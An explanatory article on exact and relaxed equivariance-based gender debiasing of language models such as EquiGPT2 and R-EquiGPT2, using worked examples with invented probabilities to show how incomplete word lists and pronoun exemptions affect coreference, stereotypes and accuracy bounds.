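# Exact and relaxed debiasing of language models, and the cost to coreference resolution

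## Pronouns, gender agreement and what debiasing tries to change

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It should favour "he" over "she" after "The king said", because a king is male, but not after "The doctor said", because "doctor" doesn't indicate gender. Models that learn from large collections of human writing tend to favour "he" in both places. Debiasing methods try to remove the preference after "doctor", but they can easily weaken the one after "king" too. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) give a similar example, in which they want balanced pronouns after "The salesperson laughed because" and a high probability for the male pronoun after "The king laughed because".

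One family of debiasing methods uses symmetry. These methods start from a list of paired words, such as "man" and "woman", and define a word swap that replaces each listed word with its partner. They then require the model to behave in mirrored ways before and after the swap. An exact method enforces this on the whole vocabulary, while a relaxed method exempts some words, softens the requirement, or deliberately keeps some gender information. The usual reason for relaxing is that the function of pronouns in English depends on gender.

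### Coreference resolution and gender agreement

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. A coreference system has to find the expressions and then sort them into groups. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, give the example of a business item in which "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she" belong in one group and "Megabucks Banking" and "the company" in another. The earlier expression that a pronoun refers back to is its antecedent.

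A general language model doesn't output such groups, but it needs the same information whenever it continues a story or answers a question about "her". Translation systems also need it, because writers can drop the pronoun in Spanish and an English translation has to supply one from context. Jurafsky and Martin mention a newspaper article about a female professor whom a translation system called "he".

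Gender agreement is the match in gender between a pronoun and the noun or name it refers to. In English, only third-person singular pronouns show it. "He" is used for males, "she" for females and "it" for things, with singular "they" as a neutral option. Agreement helps the reader rule out candidates. In "Anna told Peter that he had won", "he" fits only Peter, but in "Anna told Maria that she had won", "she" fits both women, so the reader has to rely on word order, meaning or general knowledge.

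Programs have used this for decades. Jerry Hobbs's well-known 1978 algorithm checks nearby noun phrases in a fixed order and, in its simplified form, stops at the first one that agrees with the pronoun in number, gender and person. *A Multi-Pass Sieve for Coreference Resolution* (Raghunathan, Lee and colleagues, 2010) built agreement into a system of seven passes of hand-written rules, ordered from the most precise to the least. The early passes mostly link names and nouns. The last one links pronouns, and it accepts an antecedent only if the two agree in number, gender, person, animacy and type of named entity. If the system cannot determine a value, it lets that value match anything. Expressions already linked also share their attributes, so once an early pass has linked "actress" to "Rebecca Schaeffer", the name can take the noun's gender. *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues,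 2022), which imposes the word swap on the language model GPT-2, cites the sieve paper when explaining why one of its two models leaves pronouns out of the symmetry.

The sieve looks up genders in word lists, which mix useful cues with stereotypes. One widely used list, which Shane Bergsma and Dekang Lin compiled from a large body of web news, records how often each noun phrase appears as male, female or neutral. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* that only 9.2% of the mentions of "doctor" in that list are female. That count reflects who appears in the news, while a count for "king" reflects what the word means, but a program that converts both into a gender attribute will treat them the same way. Neural systems can work without a hand-written agreement rule, but they learn from text that contains the same mixture.

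### Factual and stereotypical gender

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, distinguish factual gender from stereotypical gender. Factual gender is gender that the text specifies, whether through grammar ("he", "her"), meaning ("boy", "queen") or coreference. For example, "nurse" doesn't specify a gender on its own, but in "The nurse said his shift was over", "his" refers to the nurse and so specifies the nurse's gender. Stereotypical gender is gender that a model infers from a word that doesn't specify it, as when "nurse" or "housekeeper" raises the probability of "she" and "mechanic" raises that of "he".

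The coreference route is a problem for any method that works from a word list. A list can record that "king" is male, but whether a particular nurse is male depends on the sentence, so a list can't record it.

The same two authors use the template "[noun] examined the farmer for injuries because [pronoun] was caring" to show how close the two kinds of gender are. The experimenter hides either the noun or the pronoun. If the pronoun is hidden and the noun is "nurse", a model that favours "she" is relying on a stereotype. But if the noun is hidden and the pronoun is "she", the pronoun is real evidence about the person, and a model should use it to choose between "king" and "queen". Debiasing should remove the inference from occupation to pronoun and keep the one from pronoun to gendered noun.

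There are practical reasons to keep factual gender information. A model needs it to answer "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", and a chatbot needs it to keep using the pronouns a user has given. Mishandling gender can also harm people. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2021) describes software that extracts information from job applications, using a coreference system as a first step. If that system assumes everyone fits one of two genders, it may make more errors on applicants who do not, and those errors may count against them in hiring.

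### Invariance and equivariance

A debiasing method can aim for two kinds of symmetry, which impose different requirements. Here g is the word swap and gX is the text X after swapping. For example, if X is "he is playing chess", gX is "she is playing chess".

Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input words are swapped: f(gX) = f(X). An invariant model gives "engineer" the same probability after "The man worked as an" as after "The woman worked as an".

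Equivariance means that swapping the input swaps the output in the same way: f(gX) = g f(X). In an example from Basu and colleagues, the probability of "dad" after "he is a" must equal the probability of "mom" after "she is a". Similarly, if someone turns a photograph of an animal on its side, a program that traces the animal's outline should turn the outline too. A program that names the animal should give the same name, which is called invariance.

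For a model that continues a text X₁ with a text X₂, Basu and colleagues write the equivariance condition as

P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁).

Equivariance allows a model to connect pronouns with gender, provided that it connects "he" with "the man" as strongly as "she" with "the woman". Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" a probability of 0.02 after "The man said that". Equivariance then requires 0.30 for "she" and 0.02 for "he" after "The woman said that", but it does not require the two pronouns to be equally likely in either sentence. Invariance applied to the pronouns themselves would destroy the connection, because "he" would have to be as likely after "the woman" as after "the man".

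Equivariance becomes a stricter condition in two special cases. If the continuation contains only neutral words, which the swap leaves unchanged, as with "engineer", then gX₂ is the same as X₂ and the condition reduces to invariance. If the context contains only neutral words, as with "The doctor said", then gX₁ is the same as X₁, and "he" and "she" must be equally likely. The context includes everything the model has read, so if "My aunt is a doctor" comes first and the swap list pairs "aunt" with "uncle", the context is no longer neutral and the model may prefer "she".

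In theory, then, equivariance gives the right answer for both of the opening sentences. It makes "he" and "she" equally likely after the doctor, but lets the model favor either one after the king. The result for the king depends on "king" being on the list, because an unlisted "king" counts as a neutral word and the symmetry then makes the pronouns after it equally likely too. A swap between two genders also treats "they" as neutral, so a model can satisfy the condition after "The doctor said" while giving "they" almost no probability.

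### How researchers measure the bias and the damage

The standard tests for bias in coreference adapt the Winograd schema, a kind of puzzle in which a pronoun could grammatically refer to either of two parties and only an understanding of the situation settles which. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built a set called WinoBias from 40 occupations. Each sentence has two people, named by their jobs, and one gendered pronoun. Jurafsky and Martin give this one:

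"The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient."

The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "him" or "her". The version with "him" is pro-stereotypical, because most physicians are men in the US labour statistics that the test uses, and the one with "her" is anti-stereotypical. The 3,160 sentences come in two types. In the first, the pronoun is in a clause about the circumstances, and identifying the right person requires knowledge of the world. In the second, which includes the example above, syntax is enough. A system passes if it does equally well on the pro- and anti-stereotypical versions of both types.

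The stereotype gap measures this as accuracy on sentences that fit an occupational stereotype minus accuracy on sentences that contradict it. A system that is right on 80% of the first and 55% of the second has a gap of 25 points. Zhao and colleagues compute the gap from F1 scores (explained below) and Limisiewicz and colleagues from accuracy, so comparing figures from different papers requires some care. The stereotype labels also require care because some of the occupations are almost evenly split. In the occupational data, 95% of secretaries and 2% of carpenters are women, but WinoBias also counts salesperson, at 48%, as a male job and editor, at 52%, as a female one. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a system is good, since one that picks antecedents at random also has a gap of zero.

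Winogender, the test by Rudinger and colleagues, has one occupation per sentence and a second person with no stated job:

"The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she was already dead."

Here "she" is the passenger. If the sentence instead ends with "she knew it was too late", "she" is the paramedic. Each of 60 occupations has one template of each sort. Rudinger and colleagues fill every template with "she", "he" and "they", and name the second person either specifically or just as "someone", which makes 720 sentences. People agreed with the intended readings in 94.9% of 7,200 judgements. Because the three versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, any change in a system's answer between them comes from the pronoun. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal bias but cannot prove its absence, and Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about WinoBias.

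Both tests are designed so that the pronoun's gender never helps to find the right answer. This is an important limitation for symmetry methods, because a method could remove all gender information from a model and still score perfectly, even though the model would no longer connect "he" with "the king". Detecting this damage requires text in which gender does help.

Ordinary coreference benchmarks contain such text. The most common is OntoNotes, whose English part is roughly a million words of news, broadcasts, conversation and web pages in which people have marked the coreferring expressions by hand. The usual score on it is F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that the system found):

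F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If annotators mark 16 links and a system proposes 10, 8 of them correct, the system's precision is 0.8 (8 of 10), its recall is 0.5 (8 of 16) and its F1 is about 0.62. Published OntoNotes scores average three versions of this calculation, which count links, individual expressions and whole groups. All three combine pronouns with names and descriptions, so a loss confined to gendered pronouns looks smaller in the overall score.

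For the language model itself, the usual check is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text. Take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexities cannot be compared between models with different vocabularies, which is why Limisiewicz and colleagues omit Llama 3's perplexity when comparing it with Llama 2. Perplexity also averages over all words, so it obscures damage to pronoun prediction even more than F1 does. Suppose that one word in fifty is a gendered pronoun and that debiasing halves the probability of the right one every time. Perplexity then rises by a factor of 2 to the power 1/50,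 or about 1.4%, from 20 to 20.3. Most readers would consider that negligible, even though the model has become much worse at predicting "he" and "she".

None of these measures captures both how much useful gender information a model loses when the symmetry is exact and how much bias remains when it is relaxed. Evidence about this trade-off therefore has to come from several kinds of test.

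## How an exactly equivariant language model works, and where its pronouns fail

Basu and colleagues build an equivariant language model by running an existing model on a text and on its swapped version, then averaging the two predictions. They call the result EquiLM, or EquiGPT2 when the existing model is GPT-2. The method needs no retraining, and its only information about gender is a list of paired words. If the list is complete, the resulting model still mostly uses pronouns correctly. But a complete list is hard to write for English, and some pronouns are among the difficult words.

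### From a word list to a model

The user first chooses the demographic groups and lists the paired words. A short list for gender might contain man/woman, he/she and king/queen. Every other word in the vocabulary counts as neutral. Basu and colleagues use one pair for race (Black/White), one for sexual orientation (gay/straight), and a longer list of common gender-specific words for gender.

The list defines the word swap g. With two demographic groups, swapping twice restores the original text, so the only transformations are g and e, which changes nothing. They form a mathematical group, meaning a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, called the cyclic group of size two. With d demographic groups, each entry on the list has d words, and g replaces each word with the next one in its entry and the last word with the first. The cyclic group then has d members. In principle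 this allows an entry such as he/she/they, but replacing words one at a time would turn "he is" into "they is".

The swap also acts on the model's output, which is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. There it exchanges the probabilities of partners and leaves those of neutral words alone. To predict the word after a text x, EquiLM goes through four steps:

1. Apply every transformation in the group to x. With two demographic groups, this gives x and gx.
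2. Run the original model, M, on each version.
3. Undo the transformation in each output, so that the probability of "she" after the swapped text counts towards "he".
4. Average the outputs.

As a formula, this is

M_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹M(gx),

where the sum runs over all the transformations in the group G, |G| is their number, and g⁻¹ is the transformation that undoes g. With two demographic groups, the formula amounts to two rules. For a paired word w with partner w′,

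new P(w | x) = ½ [P(w | x) + P(w′ | gx)],

and for a neutral word n,

new P(n | x) = ½ [P(n | x) + P(n | gx)].

What happens to a pronoun depends on which of these rules applies to it.

Each prediction takes one run of the original model per transformation, so gender alone takes two. In *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks*, Baltaji, Basu and Varshney (2023) apply the method to gender, race and sexual orientation together, including combinations such as "Black woman". The full average needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs, so they propose a design whose computation grows with the sum of the group sizes, here 6, instead of the product. They reuse the earlier work's word sets and warn that, because people construct these sets, anyone who deploys the method has to choose them responsibly.

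EquiLM predicts one word at a time, but the fairness condition from the previous section, P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁), applies to whole continuations. Basu and colleagues call a model group-theoretically fair if it meets this condition for every g. Next-word equivariance is enough to meet it, because the probability of a continuation is a product of next-word probabilities. For example, the probability of "he won" after "The man said that" is the probability of "he" times the probability of "won" after "The man said that he". Equivariance makes each factor equal to the matching factor for "she won" after "The woman said that", so the products are equal too.

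### Why the average is symmetric, and in what sense it is the closest model

With two demographic groups, g undoes itself, and the average is

M_G(x) = ½ [M(x) + gM(gx)].

Now start from the swapped text instead. Swapping gx gives x again, so

M_G(gx) = ½ [M(gx) + gM(x)].

Both lines use the same two predictions, M(x) and M(gx). Applying g to the first line produces the second, which means that M_G(gx) = gM_G(x). This is exactly the equivariance condition, and it holds for any text and any original model, however biased. The argument for larger groups is the same. If h is any transformation in the group, then writing k for gh gives

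M_G(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹M(ghx) = (1/|G|) Σ hk⁻¹M(kx) = hM_G(x),

because k runs through the whole group as g does. Transforming the input only changes the order of the terms in the sum.

Many other models are equivariant, including one that gives every word the same probability. Basu and colleagues choose the average because it changes the original model least. They look for the equivariant model that minimises

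Σ ‖M(gx) − M_G(gx)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the old and new probabilities, added up over all versions of the text. Equivariance allows them to write gM_G(x) in place of M_G(gx). Undoing g inside the distance then makes no difference to its size, since this only puts the probabilities in another order, and the sum becomes

Σ ‖g⁻¹M(gx) − M_G(x)‖².

The mean of a set of points minimizes the total squared distance to them, and the averaging formula gives the mean of the points g⁻¹M(gx).

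"Closest" has a narrow meaning here, because the sum gives x and gx equal weight even if one is ordinary English and the other is something almost nobody would write. The average is also closest only among models with the symmetry that the list describes, even if that symmetry is wrong.

### When both pronouns are on the list

The examples that follow use invented probabilities, not measurements from GPT-2. In the first, man/woman and he/she are both on the list.

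| Text so far | Model | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man said that" | original | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "The woman said that" | original | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| "The man said that" | averaged | 0.375 | 0.055 |
| "The woman said that" | averaged | 0.055 | 0.375 |

The new probability of "he" after "The man said that" is the average of 0.40 and 0.35, because "she" after "The woman said that" is its mirror image. Gender agreement is almost unchanged. The matching pronoun is now about seven times as likely as the mismatched one in both sentences. The averaging only removes a small imbalance in the original model, where the ratio was 8 to 1 for the man and about 6 to 1 for the woman.

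The same rule gives "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "The doctor said that", as the condition requires. Both runs start from the same text, so if the original model gives "he" 0.30 and "she" 0.10, both words end up at 0.20.

### "Her" has two partners

The pair he/she works because each word has exactly one partner. The other English pronouns do not line up so neatly:

| Use | Masculine | Feminine |
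|---|---|---|
| Subject ("___ left") | he | she |
| Object ("I saw ___") | him | her |
| Possessive before a noun ("___ keys") | his | her |
| Possessive alone ("the keys are ___") | his | hers |

"Him" and "his" both correspond to "her", and "his" also corresponds to "hers". The averaging formula has to undo the swap, but if g turns both "his" and "him" into "her", g⁻¹ could turn "her" back into either. Basu and colleagues notice the problem and leave such words off the list for EquiGPT2. But an exact method treats any word off the list as neutral, so the model averages its probability across men and women without swapping it for another word.

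| Text so far | Model | "his" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man lost" | original | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| "The woman lost" | original | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| either text | averaged | 0.215 | 0.195 |

After "The man lost", the original model makes "his" 20 times as likely as "her". The averaged model gives the two pronouns nearly equal probabilities, and it gives the same probabilities after "The woman lost", so "his" is slightly more likely than "her" even there. For these two pronouns, the averaged model is invariant instead of equivariant.

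Unlisted pronouns also interfere with listed ones. Suppose the text so far is "The man lost his keys, so". The swap changes "man" but not "his", so the second run starts from "The woman lost his keys, so". That text describes two people, a woman and the man who owns the keys, and either "she" or "he" could come next. The averaged model therefore has weaker evidence for "he" in the original sentence, even though he/she is a proper pair.

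Leaving the words off the list does not remove the stereotypes attached to them either. If the text so far is "The nurse lost", the swap changes nothing, so EquiLM averages two identical outputs. If the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.30 and "his" 0.05, EquiLM does too. It still satisfies the fairness condition, because the condition treats "his" and "her" as neutral words, like "keys". For these pronouns, the method does the opposite of what debiasing should do, since it erases the factual gender in "The man lost" and preserves the stereotypical gender in "The nurse lost".

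A partial pairing doesn't help. If the list pairs "his" with "her" but omits "him", "The woman saw her" becomes "The man saw his". A program that analyses grammar could choose the right partner in a finished text, changing "her keys" to "his keys" and "saw her" to "saw him". However, EquiLM must also exchange the probabilities of words that have not appeared yet, and GPT-2 gives "her" a single probability that covers both uses. A correct exchange would have to split that probability differently in each context, because almost all of it belongs to the possessive after "The man lost", while most of it belongs to the object after "The man told".

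Basu and colleagues find that EquiGPT2's perplexity rises more for gender than for race or sexual orientation. They attribute this to the difficulty of deciding which gender words are paired and which are neutral. Their relaxed version, R-EquiLM, exempts pronouns from the equivariance constraint.

### Names and other unlisted words

Names raise the opposite difficulty. They usually have no obvious partner at all, so they stay off the list and count as neutral. Consider "John thanked the woman because he". The swap turns it into "John thanked the man because she", in which "she" has no antecedent. With invented numbers, and stopping before the pronoun, the effect is as follows:

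| Text so far | Model | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John thanked the woman because" | original | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "John thanked the man because" | original | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| "John thanked the woman because" | averaged | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| "John thanked the man because" | averaged | 0.55 | 0.11 |

After "John thanked the woman because", "he" can only refer to John, but its probability falls by almost half. After "John thanked the man because", the probability of "she" rises from 0.02 to 0.11, although the sentence mentions no woman. The averaging has combined predictions for a sentence in which gender distinguishes the two people with predictions for one in which it does not.

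The damage is worse when a name is the only clue to gender. "John said that" contains only neutral words, so the model must give "he" and "she" the same probability, as it does after "The doctor said that". If the original model gives "he" 0.40 and "she" 0.02, the equivariant model gives each 0.21. Ordinary narrative often introduces people by name, so this probably affects more text than the problem with "her".

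Other unlisted words are easy to overlook. The list that Basu and colleagues use contains only man/woman and he/she, so "dad" and "mom", the example from the previous section, count as neutral words. The condition then requires "dad" to be as likely after "she is a" as after "he is a". GPT-2 also has separate vocabulary entries for "he" and "He", so a full list needs both.

### What a complete swap preserves, and what no list can repair

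The swap preserves coreference when every gendered expression in a text has exactly one partner and all of them are replaced, so these failures don't show that symmetry and coreference are incompatible. Under those conditions, a pronoun and its antecedent change gender together and still agree. Two people of different genders still differ after the swap, so a pronoun that could refer to only one of them can still refer only to that person. For example, "The king told the queen that she had won" becomes "The queen told the king that he had won", and in both sentences the pronoun refers to the second person mentioned. Averaging the two predictions therefore combines two answers to the same question, as it did with "he" and "she" in the first example.

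This argument fails for "her" because the pairing is not one-to-one, and for "John" because the swap is incomplete. Both are faults in the list, at least in principle. Pairing John with a name such as Mary would work in a made-up story, because nothing else in the story depends on the character's name.

The argument also assumes that gender matters only for agreement, but some facts differ between men and women, most plainly pregnancy. Since "pregnant" is a neutral word with no sensible partner, EquiLM must make it equally likely after "The woman is" and "The man is". If the original probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0002, both become about 0.01. The model still correctly links "he" to the man in "The man told the woman that he was pregnant", so this error is factual rather than a failure of coreference.

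But pregnancy can also be evidence for a pronoun. Every word in "The pregnant patient said that" is neutral, so "he" and "she" have to be equally likely afterwards. Original probabilities of 0.40 for "she" and 0.01 for "he" both become 0.205. A better list can't prevent this, because the symmetry treats all neutral words the same way, whether they are good evidence of a person's gender, like "pregnant", or linked to gender by a stereotype, like "nurse".

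The averaged model makes similar errors about real people. The text "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize was" should lead to "Marie", and the swapped text, about the first man, should not. If the original model gives "Marie" a probability of 0.60 after the first text and 0.02 after the second, the averaged model gives it 0.31 after both. Adding names to the list of swapped words would replace this error with another. If "Marie" were paired with "Pierre", the model would have to assign the same probability to a second Nobel Prize for Pierre Curie as for Marie Curie, although she won two and he won one.

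Most of the pronoun failures come from lists that are incomplete or not one-to-one. A smaller share comes from facts that are not symmetric, and those failures would remain even with a perfect list.

### The cost of a symmetry that the text lacks

Researchers can use general results from machine learning theory to calculate how much accuracy a model must lose through such mistakes. These results come mostly from work on images and physical systems, where researchers often know that a symmetry is only partial.

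*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls a model's symmetry correct for an input x and a transformation g if gx also occurs in the data and the right answer transforms as the symmetry requires, incorrect if gx occurs but the right answer does not transform that way, and extrinsic if gx never occurs. For example, if a digit classifier must give the same answer when an image is rotated by half a turn, its symmetry is correct for a 0, which is still a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, which becomes a shape that is not a digit. The terms go back to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which describes an incorrect symmetry as "necessarily detrimental to learning".

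In the examples above, the symmetry is correct, or nearly so, for "he" after "The man said that". It is incorrect for "his" after "The man lost", because the right answer changes to "her" but the list requires it to stay the same. It is close to extrinsic for "John thanked the man because she", which people don't often write.

Wang and colleagues prove lower bounds on the error that an incorrect symmetry causes. In the simplest case, the model chooses one label for each input and must give the same label to all inputs that the transformations turn into one another. At best, it chooses the label that is right most often and is wrong on the rest. If "The man lost" accounts for 70% of the cases and "The woman lost" for 30%, and the right next words are "his" and "her", a model that must give both texts the same next word is wrong at least 30% of the time.

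Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network whose output cannot change when the image is rotated or flipped. A rotated 6 looks like a 9, so the network should give both the same output, and the theory predicts at most 50% accuracy on each. The network reached 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s, while an ordinary network reached 95% and 96%. They suggest that it exceeded the limit because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some typefaces. On the other eight digits, the two networks were about equally accurate.

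The result for labels assumes that each input has one right answer, which is rarely true of the next word in a text. A second theorem avoids this assumption because it covers numerical targets, including lists of probabilities. In this theorem, the unavoidable squared error is the variance of the target across the matching inputs, after the swap is undone in the outputs where the symmetry requires it. Both theorems assume that the model can represent any function that respects its symmetry, and that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

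To apply the second theorem, treat the invented probabilities of the original model as the true frequencies and assume that the texts about the man and the woman are equally common. In the example with "his" and "her", the average lies 0.185 from the truth for "his" and 0.175 for "her", and the squared error is

0.185² + 0.175² ≈ 0.065.

In the example with "he" and "she", the corresponding distances are 0.025 and 0.005, which give an error of 0.00065. This is a hundred times smaller than the error in the other case, and the main difference between the two cases is whether the pronouns are on the list.

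Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) show in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that any function is the sum of a symmetric part, which is its average, and an asymmetric part, which averages to zero. If a text and its swapped version are equally probable, the two parts are orthogonal, so the function's squared size is the sum of theirs. Real collections of writing meet this condition only roughly. When the condition holds and the true function is symmetric, averaging a model reduces its mean squared error by exactly the squared size of its asymmetric part.

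Elesedy and Zaidi concentrate on symmetric truths, but their split also yields the cost in the other case. Let a be the asymmetric part of the truth and b the asymmetric part of the model. Averaging removes b, so it changes the squared error by

‖a‖² − ‖a − b‖².

The averaging helps if this is negative, which happens when the model's asymmetry is further from the true asymmetry than zero is. If the model has learned an association that doesn't exist, a = 0 and removing the association improves the model. But if it has correctly learned that men lose "his" keys and women lose "her" keys, b = a and the averaging loses the full ‖a‖², which is again 0.065 for "his" and "her" in the example.

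All these results measure accuracy on text as people write it. If nurses in the training text are mostly women, preferring "she" after "The nurse said that" improves accuracy, and removing that preference lowers it, just as removing the preference for "his" after "The man lost" does. The theorems quantify the accuracy lost by imposing a symmetry, but which asymmetries a model should keep is a separate question.

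A third result comes from research on fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner and colleagues call a prediction about a person counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024), Zhou, Liu and colleagues find the most accurate predictor that satisfies this perfectly. Their two main assumptions are that group membership is independent of the hidden characteristics that also affect the outcome, and that once the group is known, the observed data determine those characteristics exactly. The best fair predictor is then the average of the best unrestricted predictions for the real person and for the counterfactual one, weighted by the two groups' shares of the population.

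This is nearly EquiLM's rule for neutral words. It covers "his" and "her" in the second example, because they are not on the list and so count as neutral, but it does not cover paired words, whose probabilities should swap. EquiLM always uses weights of one half, so it is the most accurate choice only if the two texts are equally common. If 70% of the texts are about men, the most accurate fair prediction after either text is 0.289 for "his" and 0.125 for "her". That prediction reduces the average loss by making the predictions about women worse, while EquiLM's equal weights spread the loss more evenly.

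Zhou and colleagues also calculate the extra loss that perfect fairness causes. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, as it is in perplexity, the extra loss is

I(A; Y | U),

the mutual information between the group A and the outcome Y, given the other characteristics U. This measures how much knowing the group would help to predict the outcome. In the example, A is the choice between "man" and "woman", U is the rest of the sentence, and Y is the next word. With equally common texts, and all words other than "his" and "her" counted as one, the extra loss is about 0.19, which raises the perplexity at that position by about 21%. Any model that must treat "his" and "her" as neutral pays at least this much, however large or well trained it is. Over a whole text, the increase would again be barely visible, because such positions are rare.

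The calculation assumes that the swapped text is the true counterfactual. Zhou and colleagues also consider imperfect counterfactuals and show that the remaining unfairness is at most L × ε, where ε is the largest error in the counterfactual and L limits how quickly the predictions can change with the input. They note that a model's predictions can be much less reliable when a counterfactual falls outside its training data. Wang and colleagues show a similar problem in a simulated robot sorting task where the data never included mirror images of the scenes. A network with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded in 71.5% of the trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary one. That network was trained under the constraint, whereas EquiLM adds its symmetry after training, so the size of EquiLM's loss can't be inferred from this result. But half of EquiLM's prediction after "John thanked the woman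 because he" still comes from GPT-2's prediction after "John thanked the man because she", and GPT-2 has rarely had a chance to learn from sentences of that kind.

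## How relaxed methods exempt pronouns, and what they give up

R-EquiLM, the relaxed model of Basu and colleagues, adds a third set of words to the paired and neutral ones. Words in this exempt set, which includes pronouns, keep the probabilities the original model gives them. This restores the agreement between "man" and "his" in "The man lost his keys", but it also keeps stereotypes that the exact method removes, and it breaks an inference from pronouns that the exact method can preserve.

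### The third set of words

R-EquiGPT2 uses very short lists for gender:

| Set | Words | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | man/woman | average of the word after the original text and its partner after the swapped text |
| Exempt | he, she, his, her, him | GPT-2's probability after the original text |
| Neutral | all other words | average of the word after both texts |

For an exempt word v, the rule is simply

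new P(v | x) = P(v | x).

The swap also skips exempt words in the text that the model reads, so "The man said he" becomes "The woman said he".

Basu and colleagues give two reasons for the extra set. The first is that EquiLM requires the user to sort GPT-2's whole vocabulary, about 50,000 entries, into paired and neutral words, and the extra set can hold words that are hard to classify. The second is coreference. Pronouns "often have complicated relationships with nouns", which GPT-2 may already have learned, and imposing the swap on them "may affect the performance" of the model. This is a precaution, as the paper contains no coreference test. *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger claim that coreference resolution is an issue "found in perfectly equivariant models such as EquiLM". It cites the earlier paper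 but doesn't test the claim either.

### What the exemption repairs

In the earlier example, the exact method made "his" and "her" almost equally likely after both "The man lost" and "The woman lost". R-EquiLM restores the original model's probabilities for "his" and "her", which are 0.40 and 0.02 after "The man lost" and 0.03 and 0.37 after "The woman lost". This fully restores agreement, but it also restores a small imbalance. The matching pronoun is 20 times as likely as the other after "The man lost", but only about 12 times as likely after "The woman lost".

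The exemption also corrects the predictions after "John said that" and "The pregnant patient said that", where exact equivariance made "he" and "she" equally likely. Whether "king" is on the list no longer affects these pronouns. But the exemption does not help with neutral words, so the error about "Marie" and the Nobel Prize remains.

As printed, the list also omits "himself", "herself" and "hers", as well as capitalised forms such as "He". Those words count as neutral, so "himself" has to be as likely after "The woman hurt" as after "The man hurt". The exemption prevents this failure for "his".

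### The stereotypes that remain

Basu and colleagues do not analyse what is lost by exempting pronouns. The definition alone is enough to work this out, and the examples below use invented probabilities to show how.

R-EquiLM copies GPT-2's pronoun probabilities after any text, so it can't reduce a stereotype that appears in the choice between "he" and "she". For example, after "The doctor said that", R-EquiLM leaves "he" at 0.30 and "she" at 0.10, whereas EquiLM makes them equal.

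When a text contains neither "man" nor "woman", the swap changes nothing, and R-EquiGPT2 averages two identical predictions. It then gives every word except "man" and "woman" the same probability as GPT-2 does. The WinoBias sentence about the secretary and the physician is one such text. If a tester asks which of the two "him" refers to and compares the probabilities R-EquiGPT2 gives the job titles, the answer has to match GPT-2's, so both models would have the same accuracy and stereotype gap on such a test. The matching probabilities also help to explain why R-EquiGPT2's perplexity is almost the same as GPT-2's.

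R-EquiGPT2 exempts the same five pronouns when the swap concerns race or sexual orientation. Gender agreement doesn't require this, because replacing "Black" with "White" doesn't change anyone's gender. If "he" has a probability of 0.40 after "The Black doctor said that" and 0.30 after "The White doctor said that", averaging the two would remove the difference without harming coreference, but the exemption preserves it.

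### From the pronoun back to the noun

The exemption protects only the pronouns that the model is about to write. The relaxed model can still do worse than the exact one at using pronouns already in the text.

R-EquiGPT2 doesn't swap "He" in the text "He is a good", so the text and its swapped version are identical, and the rule for paired words makes "man" and "woman" equally likely. An exact model that pairs "he" with "she" compares the text with "She is a good" instead. For this example, we assume that GPT-2 gives "woman" a probability of 0.15 and "man" 0.003 after "She is a good".

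| Text so far | Model | "man" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He is a good" | original | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| "He is a good" | exact, with he/she paired | 0.175 | 0.0025 |
| "He is a good" | relaxed | 0.101 | 0.101 |

R-EquiGPT2 therefore still infers "he" from "doctor", which debiasing should prevent, and no longer infers "man" from "he", which debiasing should preserve.

The same problem affects coreference directly. Take this text:

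"The man phoned the woman because he was lonely. The lonely one was the"

In "The man phoned the woman because he was lonely", the pronoun's gender shows that the man was lonely. The relaxed swap produces "The woman phoned the man because he was lonely", in which "he" is the person who received the call. Suppose that GPT-2 resolves the pronoun correctly in both texts, giving "man" a probability of 0.90 and "woman" 0.05. The relaxed model averages the 0.90 for "man" after the original text with the 0.05 for "woman" after the swapped one, so "man" gets 0.475. "Woman" also gets 0.475, so the model no longer favors the correct answer, because the swap changed the nouns but not the pronoun. If the swap also exchanged "he" and "she", the second text would be about a lonely woman, and the average for "man" would stay at 0.90 as long as GPT-2 handled that text equally well.

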